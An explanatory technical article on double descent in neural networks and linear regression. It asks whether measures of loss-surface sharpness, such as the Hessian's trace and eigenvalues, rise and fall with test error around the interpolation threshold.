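# Double descent in deep networks and whether sharpness tracks it

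## Test error, exact fitting and the curvature of the loss

In double descent, as a machine-learning model gets bigger or trains for longer, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak near the point where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Sharpness measures how steeply a trained model's training loss climbs when its parameters move a little, and computing it requires no new data. Many researchers think that models with low sharpness do better on new data, and between 2020 and 2022 several groups tested whether sharpness rises and falls with test error along the double-descent curve.

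### Training a network and scoring it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel values, passes it through layers that multiply and add, and outputs one score per possible label. Width is the number of units in a layer. A network with one hidden layer that sorts 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits into ten classes has 7,960 parameters with 10 hidden units and 79,510 with 100. In deeper networks, where one wide layer connects to another, the count grows roughly with the square of the width, so changing the width is a convenient way to vary model size over a wide range.

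Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. CIFAR-10, an image dataset used in much of this research, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as aeroplane, frog and truck. A loss function assigns each example a penalty, and the training loss is the average penalty over the training set. For classification, the usual penalty is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label. The penalty is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.51 for 0.6, and 4.6 for 0.01. The main alternative is squared error, the squared gap between output and target.

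Test loss is the same average over unseen examples. Test error is a cruder measure, the share of unseen examples that the network gets wrong. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 on the right label both count as correct, though their losses differ by a factor of nearly five, so test loss and test error do not always rise and fall together. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on unseen data.

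Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the computer picks a small random batch of examples, finds the small parameter change that would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and makes that change. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 is 391 steps, and some experiments run for thousands of epochs.

Researchers often corrupt some of the labels on purpose, because this label noise makes the peak in test error easier to see. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) keeps each training example's correct label with probability 1 − p and otherwise replaces it with a random wrong one, chosen once and then fixed. At p = 20%, about 10,000 of CIFAR-10's training images have a wrong label. A network interpolates the data if it reaches zero or near-zero training error even with these wrong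 labels, which can mean classifying particular pictures of trucks as frogs. The interpolation threshold is the smallest network, or the shortest training run, at which this becomes possible.

### The U-shaped curve and the second fall

For a long time statisticians taught that an exact fit is a mistake. The reasoning goes through bias and variance, and Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied it to neural networks. Suppose the right answer for some input is 10, and imagine training the same kind of model three times, each time on a fresh sample of data. A rigid model might predict 7, 8 and 9. Its average prediction, 8, is off by 2, but the predictions stay close together. A flexible model might predict 6, 10 and 14, which is right on average and all over the place. Bias is the distance from the average prediction to the right answer.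 Variance is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from their own average. For squared error the two add up exactly:

average squared error = bias² + variance

That gives 4 + 0.67 = 4.67 for the rigid model and 0 + 10.67 = 10.67 for the flexible one. The flexible model has no bias at all and does more than twice as badly. (If the answers themselves are noisy, there is a further term that no model can remove.)

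Geman and colleagues argued that a network with a single hidden unit can represent such a narrow range of functions that its bias is probably large. A network with enough units interpolates the data, and the danger is high variance. Joining noisy data points with a line shows why. If the measurements were repeated many times and a new line drawn each time, the noise would average out and the lines would be right on average at each data point, but any one line includes the full noise of the measurement there.

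As models grow, bias falls and variance rises, and their sum follows a U-shaped curve. The modeller's job is to find the model size at the bottom of the curve. Smaller models underfit, and larger ones overfit by fitting accidental features of the training sample. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) quotes a textbook's statement that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

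This argument has a gap, though. The split of error into bias and variance is an algebraic identity, and it doesn't require variance to rise when bias falls. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) makes this criticism of the textbooks. Even Geman and colleagues, who saw the expected trade-off on artificial data, reported "a somewhat more complex picture" for handwritten numerals. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) measured the two terms and found that both can fall as a network gets wider.

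*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, in the image networks it covers, bias falls steadily with width while variance rises and then falls. The shape of the total error depends on which term is larger. If bias dominates, the total falls throughout, which was the most common case. If variance dominates, the total rises and then falls. Between these extremes, it can fall, rise and fall again.

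The double-descent curve shows how test error changes with network size. Tiny networks have high error on both training and test data. As the network grows, both errors fall until test error reaches a low point and starts to rise, while training error keeps falling. Test error peaks at about the size where training error reaches zero. Beyond that size, training error stays at zero and test error falls again, typically to below its earlier low point, according to Belkin and colleagues. The test error of a single large network can follow the same pattern over the epochs of one training run. Researchers call the pattern over network size model-wise double descent and the pattern over epochs epoch-wise double descent.

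Nakkiran and colleagues offer an intuition for why a model that can barely fit its training data has high test error. At the threshold there is "effectively only one model" that fits the data, and forcing it to fit every slightly wrong label ruins its overall shape. A larger network can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels without much damage elsewhere. This explanation has a theoretical justification for linear models, but for deep networks they present it as a belief consistent with their experiments.

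### The loss as a surface over the parameters

With the training data fixed, the training loss depends only on the parameters. For a model with two parameters, the loss can be drawn as a landscape, where each point on the ground is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. Training goes downhill and ends near the bottom of a valley. A real network has millions of parameters, too many to picture this way, but the calculus is the same.

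Take a bowl with one steep and one shallow direction:

L(a, b) = 50a² + ½b²

The loss is lowest at a = b = 0. A step of 0.1 from there raises the loss by 0.5 along a and by 0.005 along b. The second derivative captures this difference because it measures how quickly the slope changes. It is 100 along a and 1 along b.

The Hessian is the square table of all the second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per parameter. For this bowl it has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Usually the steep and shallow directions run at an angle to the parameter axes, so the off-diagonal entries are not zero and the diagonal no longer gives the curvatures along those directions. The eigenvalues do. They are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, and a step of length d from the bottom along one of these raises the loss by ½ × eigenvalue × d². The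 trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which always equals the sum of the eigenvalues, here 101. If every parameter is changed by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the loss in this bowl rises on average by ½ × 0.01 × 101, or about 0.5, and nearly all of that rise comes from the steep direction.

Unlike a bowl, the loss surface of a model that fits its data exactly can have flat directions at its minimum. Suppose a model with two parameters predicts a + b, and the only training example has the target 1. The squared error, (a + b − 1)², is zero along the entire line a + b = 1, so the surface is a trough. Its Hessian has the eigenvalue 4 across the trough and 0 along it. The example determines the sum of a and b but not their difference.

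Huang and Deng's review article *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the lowest regions of large networks' loss surfaces as connected sheets of solutions, usually without isolated low points. It reports that the Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. "The curvature" at a solution can therefore mean several things, including the largest eigenvalue, the trace, or the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, and there is no reason to expect these to change together.

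### Why a flat solution might do better on new data

Sharpness is a loose name for any measure of how fast the training loss rises when the parameters move slightly, and flatness is low sharpness. The idea that flatness is good goes back at least to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant.

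They argue that a solution in a wide, flat region takes fewer bits to specify because its parameters need less precision. In the bowl above, if the loss may rise by at most 0.005, b can be off by 0.1 but a by only 0.01, so a needs one more decimal place than b, or about 3.3 extra bits. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the model with the shortest description. By that standard the flat solution is simpler, and simpler models tend to generalise better.

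Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used the idea of sharp and flat minima to try to explain why training modern networks with very large batches gives worse test results. They described a sharp minimum as one where the Hessian of the loss has a significant number of large positive eigenvalues, and a flat minimum as one where it has many small eigenvalues.

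*Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (Bisla, Wang and Choromanska, 2022) gives another argument, which is easier to picture. The training loss and the test loss are both surfaces over the same parameters. Training and test examples come from the same source, so the two surfaces should have similar shapes, but they come from different samples and will not line up exactly. The test surface can be pictured as the training surface shifted a little to one side. Training ends at the bottom of a valley in the training surface, and the same spot on the test surface is slightly up the valley wall. The test loss there is barely higher than the training loss if the valley is wide, but much higher if it is narrow.

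*ZENITH* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, turns the picture into a formula. Write Δ for the slide (how far, and in which direction, the test surface is out of line), H for the Hessian at the bottom of the training valley, and λ for its largest eigenvalue. Then

test loss − training loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ λ‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the slide. The middle expression is just the height gained by walking a distance Δ away from the bottom. In the bowl, a slide of length 0.1 opens a gap of 0.5 if it happens to run along a and 0.005 if it runs along b. The bound on the right is the worst case, and a steep direction does no harm at all if the slide misses it.

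This argument is appealing, but it assumes, among other things, that the test surface is a shifted copy of the training surface. If the model in the trough example predicts a − b for a test example, the test loss curves along the direction in which the training loss is level, so no shift can turn one surface into the other. Networks well past the interpolation threshold have many such level directions, so the assumption is doubtful in the same regime where test error falls for the second time.

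The argument also compares two minima of the same loss surface. Networks of different widths have different numbers of parameters and therefore different surfaces, and the shift between the training and test surfaces need not be the same size for each. A wider network could have a flatter minimum and still show a larger increase in loss because its shift was larger. The surface does stay the same over the epochs of a single training run, but most points along the way are not minima, and the formula omits a gradient term that is generally nonzero away from a minimum.

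Flatter minima do not always generalise better. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on large datasets, then examined them on the loss surface of a small subset of the data. On that surface, these networks sat in smaller valleys than networks trained only on the subset, yet they did far better on new data. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report that techniques meant to improve generalisation often lead to sharper solutions, sometimes with better test results. Huang and Deng call the link between flatness and generalisation a heuristic, which seems about right.

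The heuristic that flatness goes with good generalisation can be tested. If it holds, and test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, then sharpness should rise towards the threshold and fall beyond it. A sharpness measure that did this throughout a sweep of model size or training time would track test error and locate its peak from the training data alone.

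## How test error changes as networks grow and train longer

Physicists studying simple learning machines plotted the second fall in test error around 1990, before deep learning. They usually plotted error against the amount of data, while later researchers used model size.

### Linear classifiers around 1990

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the curve to experiments that Vallet and two co-workers published in 1989. They used least squares to fit a linear classifier, which predicts a class from a weighted sum of the inputs. When many sets of weights fitted the training examples exactly, the method picked the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the pseudo-inverse or minimum-norm solution. On artificial data, the classifier's test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again as the number of training examples grew.

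Test error peaks where the number of examples, n, equals the number of weights, N. Physicists therefore plotted error against the ratio α = n/N, which puts the peak at α = 1 whatever the classifier's size. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings and with N going to infinity, that the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as α moves away from 1. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives the error at the peak as 0.5, which is chance level for two classes, even though the classifier there reproduces every training label.

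In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of input features on real data and got curves that Loog and colleagues judge quite similar to the famous ones of 2019. Skurichina and Duin had found in 1998 that adding random features could improve a classifier at the peak of its error curve. The linear support vector machine and the perceptron of maximal stability, which both place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples, had no peak in these studies and improved steadily.

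### The name, and the first neural networks

Belkin and colleagues, who named the effect, suggested that earlier researchers may have overlooked it. Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. When they used richer models, they almost always added regularisation (any method that keeps a model from an extreme fit), which can hide the peak. Loog and colleagues wrote their letter to correct this history, though they acknowledge that the 2019 findings went well beyond minimum-norm regression.

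A random features model is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. On 10,000 handwritten digits, its test error peaked at 10,000 features, where it had no predictive ability. With more features, its test error fell below that of the best smaller model.

Belkin and colleagues then trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The network has ten outputs, one per class, so fitting the data means matching 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 numbers. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. By the same rule, the peak for ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, would come at around a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks of the time had. They wrote that the old U-shaped curve describes such networks better.

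### Deep networks of growing width

Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the peak in larger networks of kinds in use in 2019. One was ResNet18, an 18-layer image network with shortcut connections that carry a signal past some of the layers. Its four blocks have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters (small pattern detectors). The researchers varied the width k from 1 to 64, where 64 gives the standard network. They scaled a plain five-layer convolutional network the same way. At k = 64 it has about 1.56 million parameters and can exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For translation they used six-layer transformers, the design behind today's language models, and varied the length of the list of numbers that represents each word or word fragment.

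The networks trained for a long time so that each would fit as much of the data as it could. The ResNets ran for 4,000 epochs, about 1.6 million steps, with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The convolutional networks mostly ran for 500,000 steps of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The experiments used no explicit regularisation unless they were testing its effect.

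With 15% label noise on CIFAR-10, the ResNet's test error falls as the network gets wider, rises as training error approaches zero, and then falls again up to width parameter k = 64. Without label noise, the curve has only a plateau near the interpolation threshold. Adding 5, 10 or 20% noise turns the plateau into a peak. More noise makes the peak more prominent and moves it to wider networks, since a network needs more capacity to memorise more wrong labels.

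The paper gives the positions and heights of these peaks as plots, not as lists of numbers, and the heights need some care. The plot for 15% noise counts errors against test labels that are themselves noisy, while most of the others use clean test labels. If noise replaces a share p of the labels with random wrong ones from the other nine classes, then

error on noisy labels = p + (1 − 10p/9) × error on clean labels

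With label noise at p = 15%, a perfect classifier has 15% error on the noisy labels, and one with 10% error on clean labels has about 23%. Error on noisy labels is a linear function of error on clean labels, so converting between them changes the height of a peak but not its position.

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over 100 classes instead of 10, so it is harder to fit. The ResNets and convolutional networks trained on it showed a peak in test error without added label noise. The transformers' test loss also peaked without added noise, on German–English and English–French translation. Adversarial training, which fits a network to images altered to fool it, also gave a prominent peak in error on altered test images, again without label noise.

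They also trained sets of five ResNets, drawing the 15% label noise separately for each network, and had the five vote on every test image. Voting reduced test error most near the threshold, as one would expect if networks' errors there vary a lot between training runs.

### Longer training and more data

In their epoch-wise experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues held the network fixed and followed its test error over training. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the test error of a wide ResNet18 falls, rises around the time the network begins to fit the whole training set, and then falls again. A network of medium width, which barely reaches zero training error by the end, has test error that falls and then rises, so it does best if training stops early. A narrow network never gets near zero training error, and its test error keeps falling slowly.

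The pattern held with three optimisers and three schedules for the learning rate (the size of each step), and the peak in test error moved with the point at which the network interpolated its training data. Sometimes, as with 10% noise, the final test error was lower than the first minimum. Someone who stops training as soon as test error starts to rise can therefore stop too soon.

Their summary of the experiments shows how differently the two kinds of peak depend on noise:

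| Data and network | Added label noise | Peak over width | Peak over epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | none | yes | not reported |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
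| CIFAR-100, convolutional, SGD | none | yes | no |
| Translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

Every epoch-wise peak in the table occurs with label noise. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the noise from the training labels eliminated epoch-wise double descent. A later section takes up the question of why noise matters so much over training time.

The last sweep varied the number of training examples. More data lowers the test-error curve overall, but it also moves the peak towards larger models, because fitting more examples takes a bigger network. For models between the old peak and the new one, the two effects can cancel. On CIFAR-10, four times as much data did not help convolutional networks of certain widths when they were trained to completion. For some transformers, going from 4,000 to 18,000 translation examples increased test loss. Vallet's experiment showed the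 same effect in a linear classifier.

### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues tie the three sweeps together with a quantity they call effective model complexity, or EMC. Write T for a training procedure, which covers the architecture, the optimiser and the number of epochs, and D for the source of the data, label noise included. Then

EMC(T) = max { n : E[Error_S(T(S))] ≤ ε }

Here S is a set of n examples drawn from D, T(S) is the network trained on them, Error_S is its error on those examples, and E is the average over draws of S. EMC is the largest number of examples that the training procedure can fit almost perfectly.

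They set the tolerance ε to 0.1 by rule of thumb. This is looser than it sounds, because with 20% label noise, a network at 10% training error has already memorised at least half of the wrong labels.

Suppose a certain ResNet can fit 20,000 images with noisy labels after 100 epochs and 50,000 after 500. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the network's test error on it should peak somewhere around epoch 500. A wider network reaches the peak sooner. Extra label noise delays the peak, as does data augmentation, which gives the network more versions of each image to fit.

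They hypothesize that when EMC is well below or well above n, any change that raises EMC lowers test error. When EMC is close to n, raising it may help or hurt. Widening a network or training it longer raises EMC past a fixed n, and adding data raises n past a fixed EMC. All three pass through the point where EMC equals n, which explains why test error peaks in each case. Older complexity measures such as Rademacher complexity, which measures how well an architecture can fit random labels, cannot locate the peak because they ignore the actual labels and the length of training, both of which move it.

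The hypothesis is imprecise, though, as they acknowledge. They have no principled way to choose ε, no formal definition of "well below", and no account of how wide the critical interval is. The hypothesis predicts roughly where a peak can occur but not how high it will be, so a smooth curve through the threshold doesn't refute it. It also doesn't explain why the peak occurs. That is better understood in linear regression, which the next section covers.

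### When the peak is visible

Later work has confirmed the role of label noise. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained one-hidden-layer networks on 4,000 digits and convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the peak in test error was higher with more label noise. On digits without added label noise the peak was very small, and they attribute it to mistakes in the original labels.

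They also compared pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, checking whether images that sit close together inside one network also sit close together inside the other. The disagreement between networks rose and fell much as the test error did. Measuring this disagreement required test images but no test labels.

The results without label noise are less settled. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports double descent for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 even at 0% noise, where Nakkiran and colleagues saw only a plateau. On clean CIFAR-100, Nakkiran and colleagues reported a peak in test error for the same architecture. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, tried to reproduce the published ResNet18 curves without added noise and found clear double descent in test loss, but it appeared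 in test error only when they corrupted 20% of the labels.

Test loss can easily peak without a peak in test error, because being more confident in a wrong answer increases cross-entropy but still counts as one error. If networks near the threshold make about the same number of mistakes as other networks but are more confident in them, only the loss will peak. Anyone who claims that some quantity tracks double descent therefore has to specify whether it tracks test loss or test error. Maddox's group compared their curvature measure mainly with test loss.

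Nakkiran and colleagues treat label noise as a stand-in for a more general mismatch between the data and what the model can easily represent. They point out that noise generated by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn would produce the same peak as random noise, even though a perfect classifier could in principle undo it. On this view, test error on CIFAR-100 peaks without added noise because the dataset is already hard.

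Training on random crops and mirror images also moves the interpolation threshold, and the test-error peak with it, to wider networks. Comparing a sharpness curve with a test-error curve therefore requires the same training recipe for both. Stopping each run at its best epoch usually removes the peak because the network stops training before it fits the noise, but ResNets on clean CIFAR-100 still showed a peak. Explicit regularisation can also flatten the peak, as a later section discusses.

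The peak also depends on training a single network. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with an approximate Bayesian predictor, which averages the outputs of many networks sampled according to how well they fit the data and a prior. The average showed no pronounced peak. They then gave the training images completely random labels. With ten classes and nothing to learn, the best possible test loss is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, which comes from giving each class equal probability. The Bayesian average stayed near that value, while the single network's loss at the peak was roughly four times the average's. Most of the single network's excess loss came from memorising the random labels and becoming confident about them.

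The loss function also matters, as the physicists' results for maximal-margin classifiers had suggested. In *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, Liu, Cai and Li (2025) distinguish losses that can reach their minimum with finite weights from losses that only approach it as the weights grow without limit. Squared error reaches zero when the outputs equal the targets, but cross-entropy reaches zero only if the network gives the right label a probability of exactly 1, which requires infinitely large scores. They argue that a clear second fall in test error is associated with losses that, like squared error, can reach their minimum with finite weights.

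One study tested four networks that predict how long a patient has until some event, such as death or relapse. All four use losses that can be fully minimized only with infinite weights. On simulated patients, test loss fell a second time clearly in one model and weakly in another, but in both it stayed above its earlier low point. In the other two, it dipped briefly after the threshold and then rose steeply. The second fall therefore gave no reason to prefer a very large network for these models.

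Finite weights can't be the whole explanation, because Nakkiran and colleagues trained their image networks with cross-entropy and the test error still clearly fell a second time. Part of the difference may again come from measuring error in one case and loss in the other.

### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent in decision trees, boosting and linear regression. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar reran those experiments in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) and concluded that the second fall in test error comes from a change in the quantity plotted on the horizontal axis.

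Decision trees are the easiest case. A tree sorts each input into one of its leaves and predicts the average label of the training examples there. With 10,000 training examples, it can have at most 10,000 leaves. To add parameters beyond that, the original experiment averaged several fully grown trees, so the axis counts leaves up to the threshold and trees beyond it. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately. Test error followed an ordinary U or L shape as they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, and it only fell as they added trees with the number of leaves fixed. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

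In linear regression, adding features has a different effect once their number passes n, the number of training examples. This change is easy to miss because the experimenter does the same thing throughout. Up to n, each feature adds another coefficient to fit. Past n, the minimum-norm solution still fits only n independent directions, and the extra features improve the choice of those directions. When Curth and colleagues varied the two effects separately, they could place the peak in test error wherever they chose, or produce several peaks. They also found a second fall in test error in models that never interpolate their training data.

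They propose counting the parameters that a model effectively uses. In all of these methods a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. For a set of m inputs x₁, …, x_m, with s(x) the list of weights behind the prediction at x, the effective number of parameters is

p = (n/m) × Σ ‖s(x_j)‖²

where ‖s(x_j)‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A model that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples puts a weight of 1/k on each, so p = n/k. With 10,000 examples, copying the single nearest label uses 10,000 effective parameters and averaging 100 labels uses 100. When Curth and colleagues measured p on unseen inputs, it stopped rising at the switch and then came down. Plotted against it, the double-descent curves fold back into a U.

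Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep networks out of their analysis, and their objection is suggestive at most there. Widening a ResNet involves no visible switch from one way of adding parameters to another, but linear regression had no visible switch either, so the objection could still apply. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applies the complexity measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen examples. That supports the view that width is a poor gauge of complexity past the threshold. The peak remains, though, because a network near the threshold still does worse than a narrower or wider one, whichever measure is on the axis. The epoch-wise curve involves no added parameters, so a switch in how they are added cannot explain it.

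In the linear-regression experiment, p measured on the training inputs stays at n for every model past the threshold, while p measured on unseen inputs falls. A quantity computed from training data alone can therefore miss the second fall in test error, and whether sharpness does has to be checked case by case.

### Language models and diffusion models

Researchers have since found the peak outside image classification. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports it in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their test loss peaks at a model size that grows in proportion to the number of training examples, as in random features models.

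*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how test loss changes with the size of language models or vision transformers. It suggests early stopping and stochastic gradient descent as possible reasons, and classifies double descent as irrelevant in practice.

The size of the training set may be another reason the scaling studies show no peak. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) compares the amount of information in a training set with the amount a language model can store. Test loss rose as the training set approached the model's capacity and dropped quickly once the data exceeded it. Language models therefore show the peak when the training set is small enough to memorise. The models in the scaling studies had far more text than that, which would put them on the same side of the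 threshold as the ImageNet networks of 2019.

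## Why error peaks in linear regression while curvature does not

In linear regression, both the test error and the curvature can be calculated by hand. The test error rises sharply at the interpolation threshold, while the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian vary smoothly across it.

### Fitting n examples with p features

Each of n training examples has p features, which are independent random numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The label is a weighted sum of the features plus Gaussian noise of variance s:

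y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_p x_p + noise

The model has one parameter per feature, and the goal is to recover the true weights β from the examples. X is the matrix of features, with one row per example and one column per feature, and the training loss is half the average squared error.

When the model has fewer weights (p) than training examples (n), a single set of weights ŵ minimises the loss, and it misses most labels by a little. Once p reaches n, the model can fit every label exactly, including the noise, so p = n is called the interpolation threshold. Beyond it, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and least squares picks the one with the smallest norm. Gradient descent starting from zero weights reaches the same solution, because each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit that such combinations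 can produce.

Since the features are independent and have variance 1, the average squared error on a new example is s + ‖ŵ − β‖². No model can remove the s term. The second term, the squared distance between the estimated and true weights, is the excess error.

### Why the noise blows up at the threshold

Suppose a linear model is trained on one example with one feature. If the feature is 0.01 and the label noise is 1, fitting the label makes the weight wrong by 1/0.01 = 100, so the prediction on a new example whose feature is 1 is off by 100. If the training example also has a second feature with value 1, the minimum-norm solution gives each feature a weight proportional to its value, and the noise moves the weights by a distance of only about 1. The noise now causes a large error only when both features are tiny. Averaged over random features, the squared error due to noise is infinite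 for p = 1 and p = 2 features, s for p = 3, and s/8 for p = 10, where s is the noise variance.

Past the threshold, the excess error depends on the part of each example's feature list that is not a linear combination of the others. The other n − 1 examples span n − 1 of the p directions, leaving p − n + 1 for this part, so its squared length is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians. The average of one over a sum of k squared standard Gaussians is 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3, and infinite otherwise. Each example adds s times this average with k = p − n + 1, which is s/(p − n − 1), so the n examples together add ns/(p − n − 1) to the excess error.

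Below the threshold the same argument works with the features and the examples swapped. A feature's column has n entries, the other p − 1 columns can reproduce part of it, and n − p + 1 directions are left. Each of the p weights then has variance s/(n − p − 1). The noise part of the excess error is therefore

s·p / (n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2

s·n / (p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2

Belkin, Hsu and Xu proved these formulas for every n and p in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019). The expected error, averaged over possible training sets, is infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1. Any particular training set still gives a finite error, though it is sometimes very large.

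Past the threshold there is also a bias. The examples give information about only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weights to zero along all the others, which adds ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) to the error on average. With n = 100, s = 1 and ‖β‖² = 1, the total excess error is 11.2 at p = 110, 1.51 at p = 200 and 1.01 at p = 1000. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1, so in this version of the problem the second fall ends at a model that does no better than that.

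That happens partly because the target changes as p grows. Every feature in the model also helps determine the label, so a larger p means more true weights to find. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also study a fixed target that depends on D features, and give the model a random p of them. In their example, D is 100, n is 40, the squared true weights ‖β‖² add up to 1 and the noise variance s is 0.04. The total error, noise included, is 1.04 with no features, 3.2 with 30 features, infinite around 40 and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model is best here, as it is whenever ‖β‖²/s is larger than D/(D − n − 1), which is 1.7 in this example. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections* (Bach, 2024) also proves double descent for a fixed prediction problem, with random projections of the inputs as the features.

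The large model does best only when the modeller doesn't know which features matter and so picks them at random. Suppose instead that the squared true weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the modeller knows the order and adds the most important features first. By the same formula, the error is lowest with 14 features, at about 0.12, and is 0.67 with all 100.

### What counts as noise, and what counts as a feature

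If the model leaves out some of the features that affect the labels, the formulas still hold, but the squared weights of the missing features add to s, so those features act as noise. Belkin, Hsu and Xu's second model, built from waves on a circle, has no label noise, yet its expected error is still infinite around p = n. *Double Descent Demystified*, a tutorial on the linear case, splits each label into the part that the best linear model captures and a remainder, which may be random or a fixed pattern that the model cannot represent. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly treated label noise in deep networks as a stand-in for mismatch between the data and the model.

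Counting parameters can also put the peak in the wrong place, because some features may be combinations of others. In an appendix, *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) adds such redundant features. With one for each original feature, the peak moves from p = n to p = 2n. The peak occurs where the number of independent features, the rank of X, reaches the number of examples.

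No peak appears if the rank of the features never reaches the number of examples. Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, study regression on the outputs of a fixed network. They find that, with many examples and almost no regularisation, the noise part of the test error is s·α/(1 − α), where α is the rank divided by the number of examples. With a rank of p this is s·p/(n − p), the formula above without the −1. They also test a linear echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed random connections and trained output weights. Old inputs fade from its state so quickly that its features have a low rank in practice. Its test error did not peak at the usual threshold, while the error with random projections did.

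### The curvature at the solution

The Hessian of the training loss is X′X/n, where X′ is the transpose of X. Its entry for features j and k is the average of x_j x_k over the training examples. The diagonal entries are averages of squared standard Gaussians, so each is about 1 and the trace is about p.

With infinite data, all the eigenvalues would be 1. A finite sample spreads them out. By random matrix theory, when n and p are both large, the non-zero eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))². The table lists these limits and the noise part of the error for n = 100 and s = 1. The scaled column is for features divided by √p.

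| Features p | Noise part of error | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue, scaled | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 50 | 2.9 | 0.058 | 0.086 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 3.8 | 0.042 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | infinite | 100 | 4.0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 110 | 4.2 | 0.038 | 0.0024 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 200 | 5.8 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.11 | 1000 | 17.3 | 0.017 | 4.7 |

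The trace and the largest eigenvalue keep rising as p grows, with no unusual change at p = 100. By these two measures, the model with 1000 features is by far the sharpest, yet it has the smallest noise error in the table.

Dividing the features by √p reverses the trend in the largest eigenvalue and keeps the trace at 1 for every p, but it does not change the predictions. Each weight grows by a factor of √p to compensate, and scaling all the weights equally does not change which solution has the smallest norm. The test error is therefore identical in both versions, even though larger models are sharper in one and flatter in the other. An argument about generalisation therefore cannot depend on which scaling is used.

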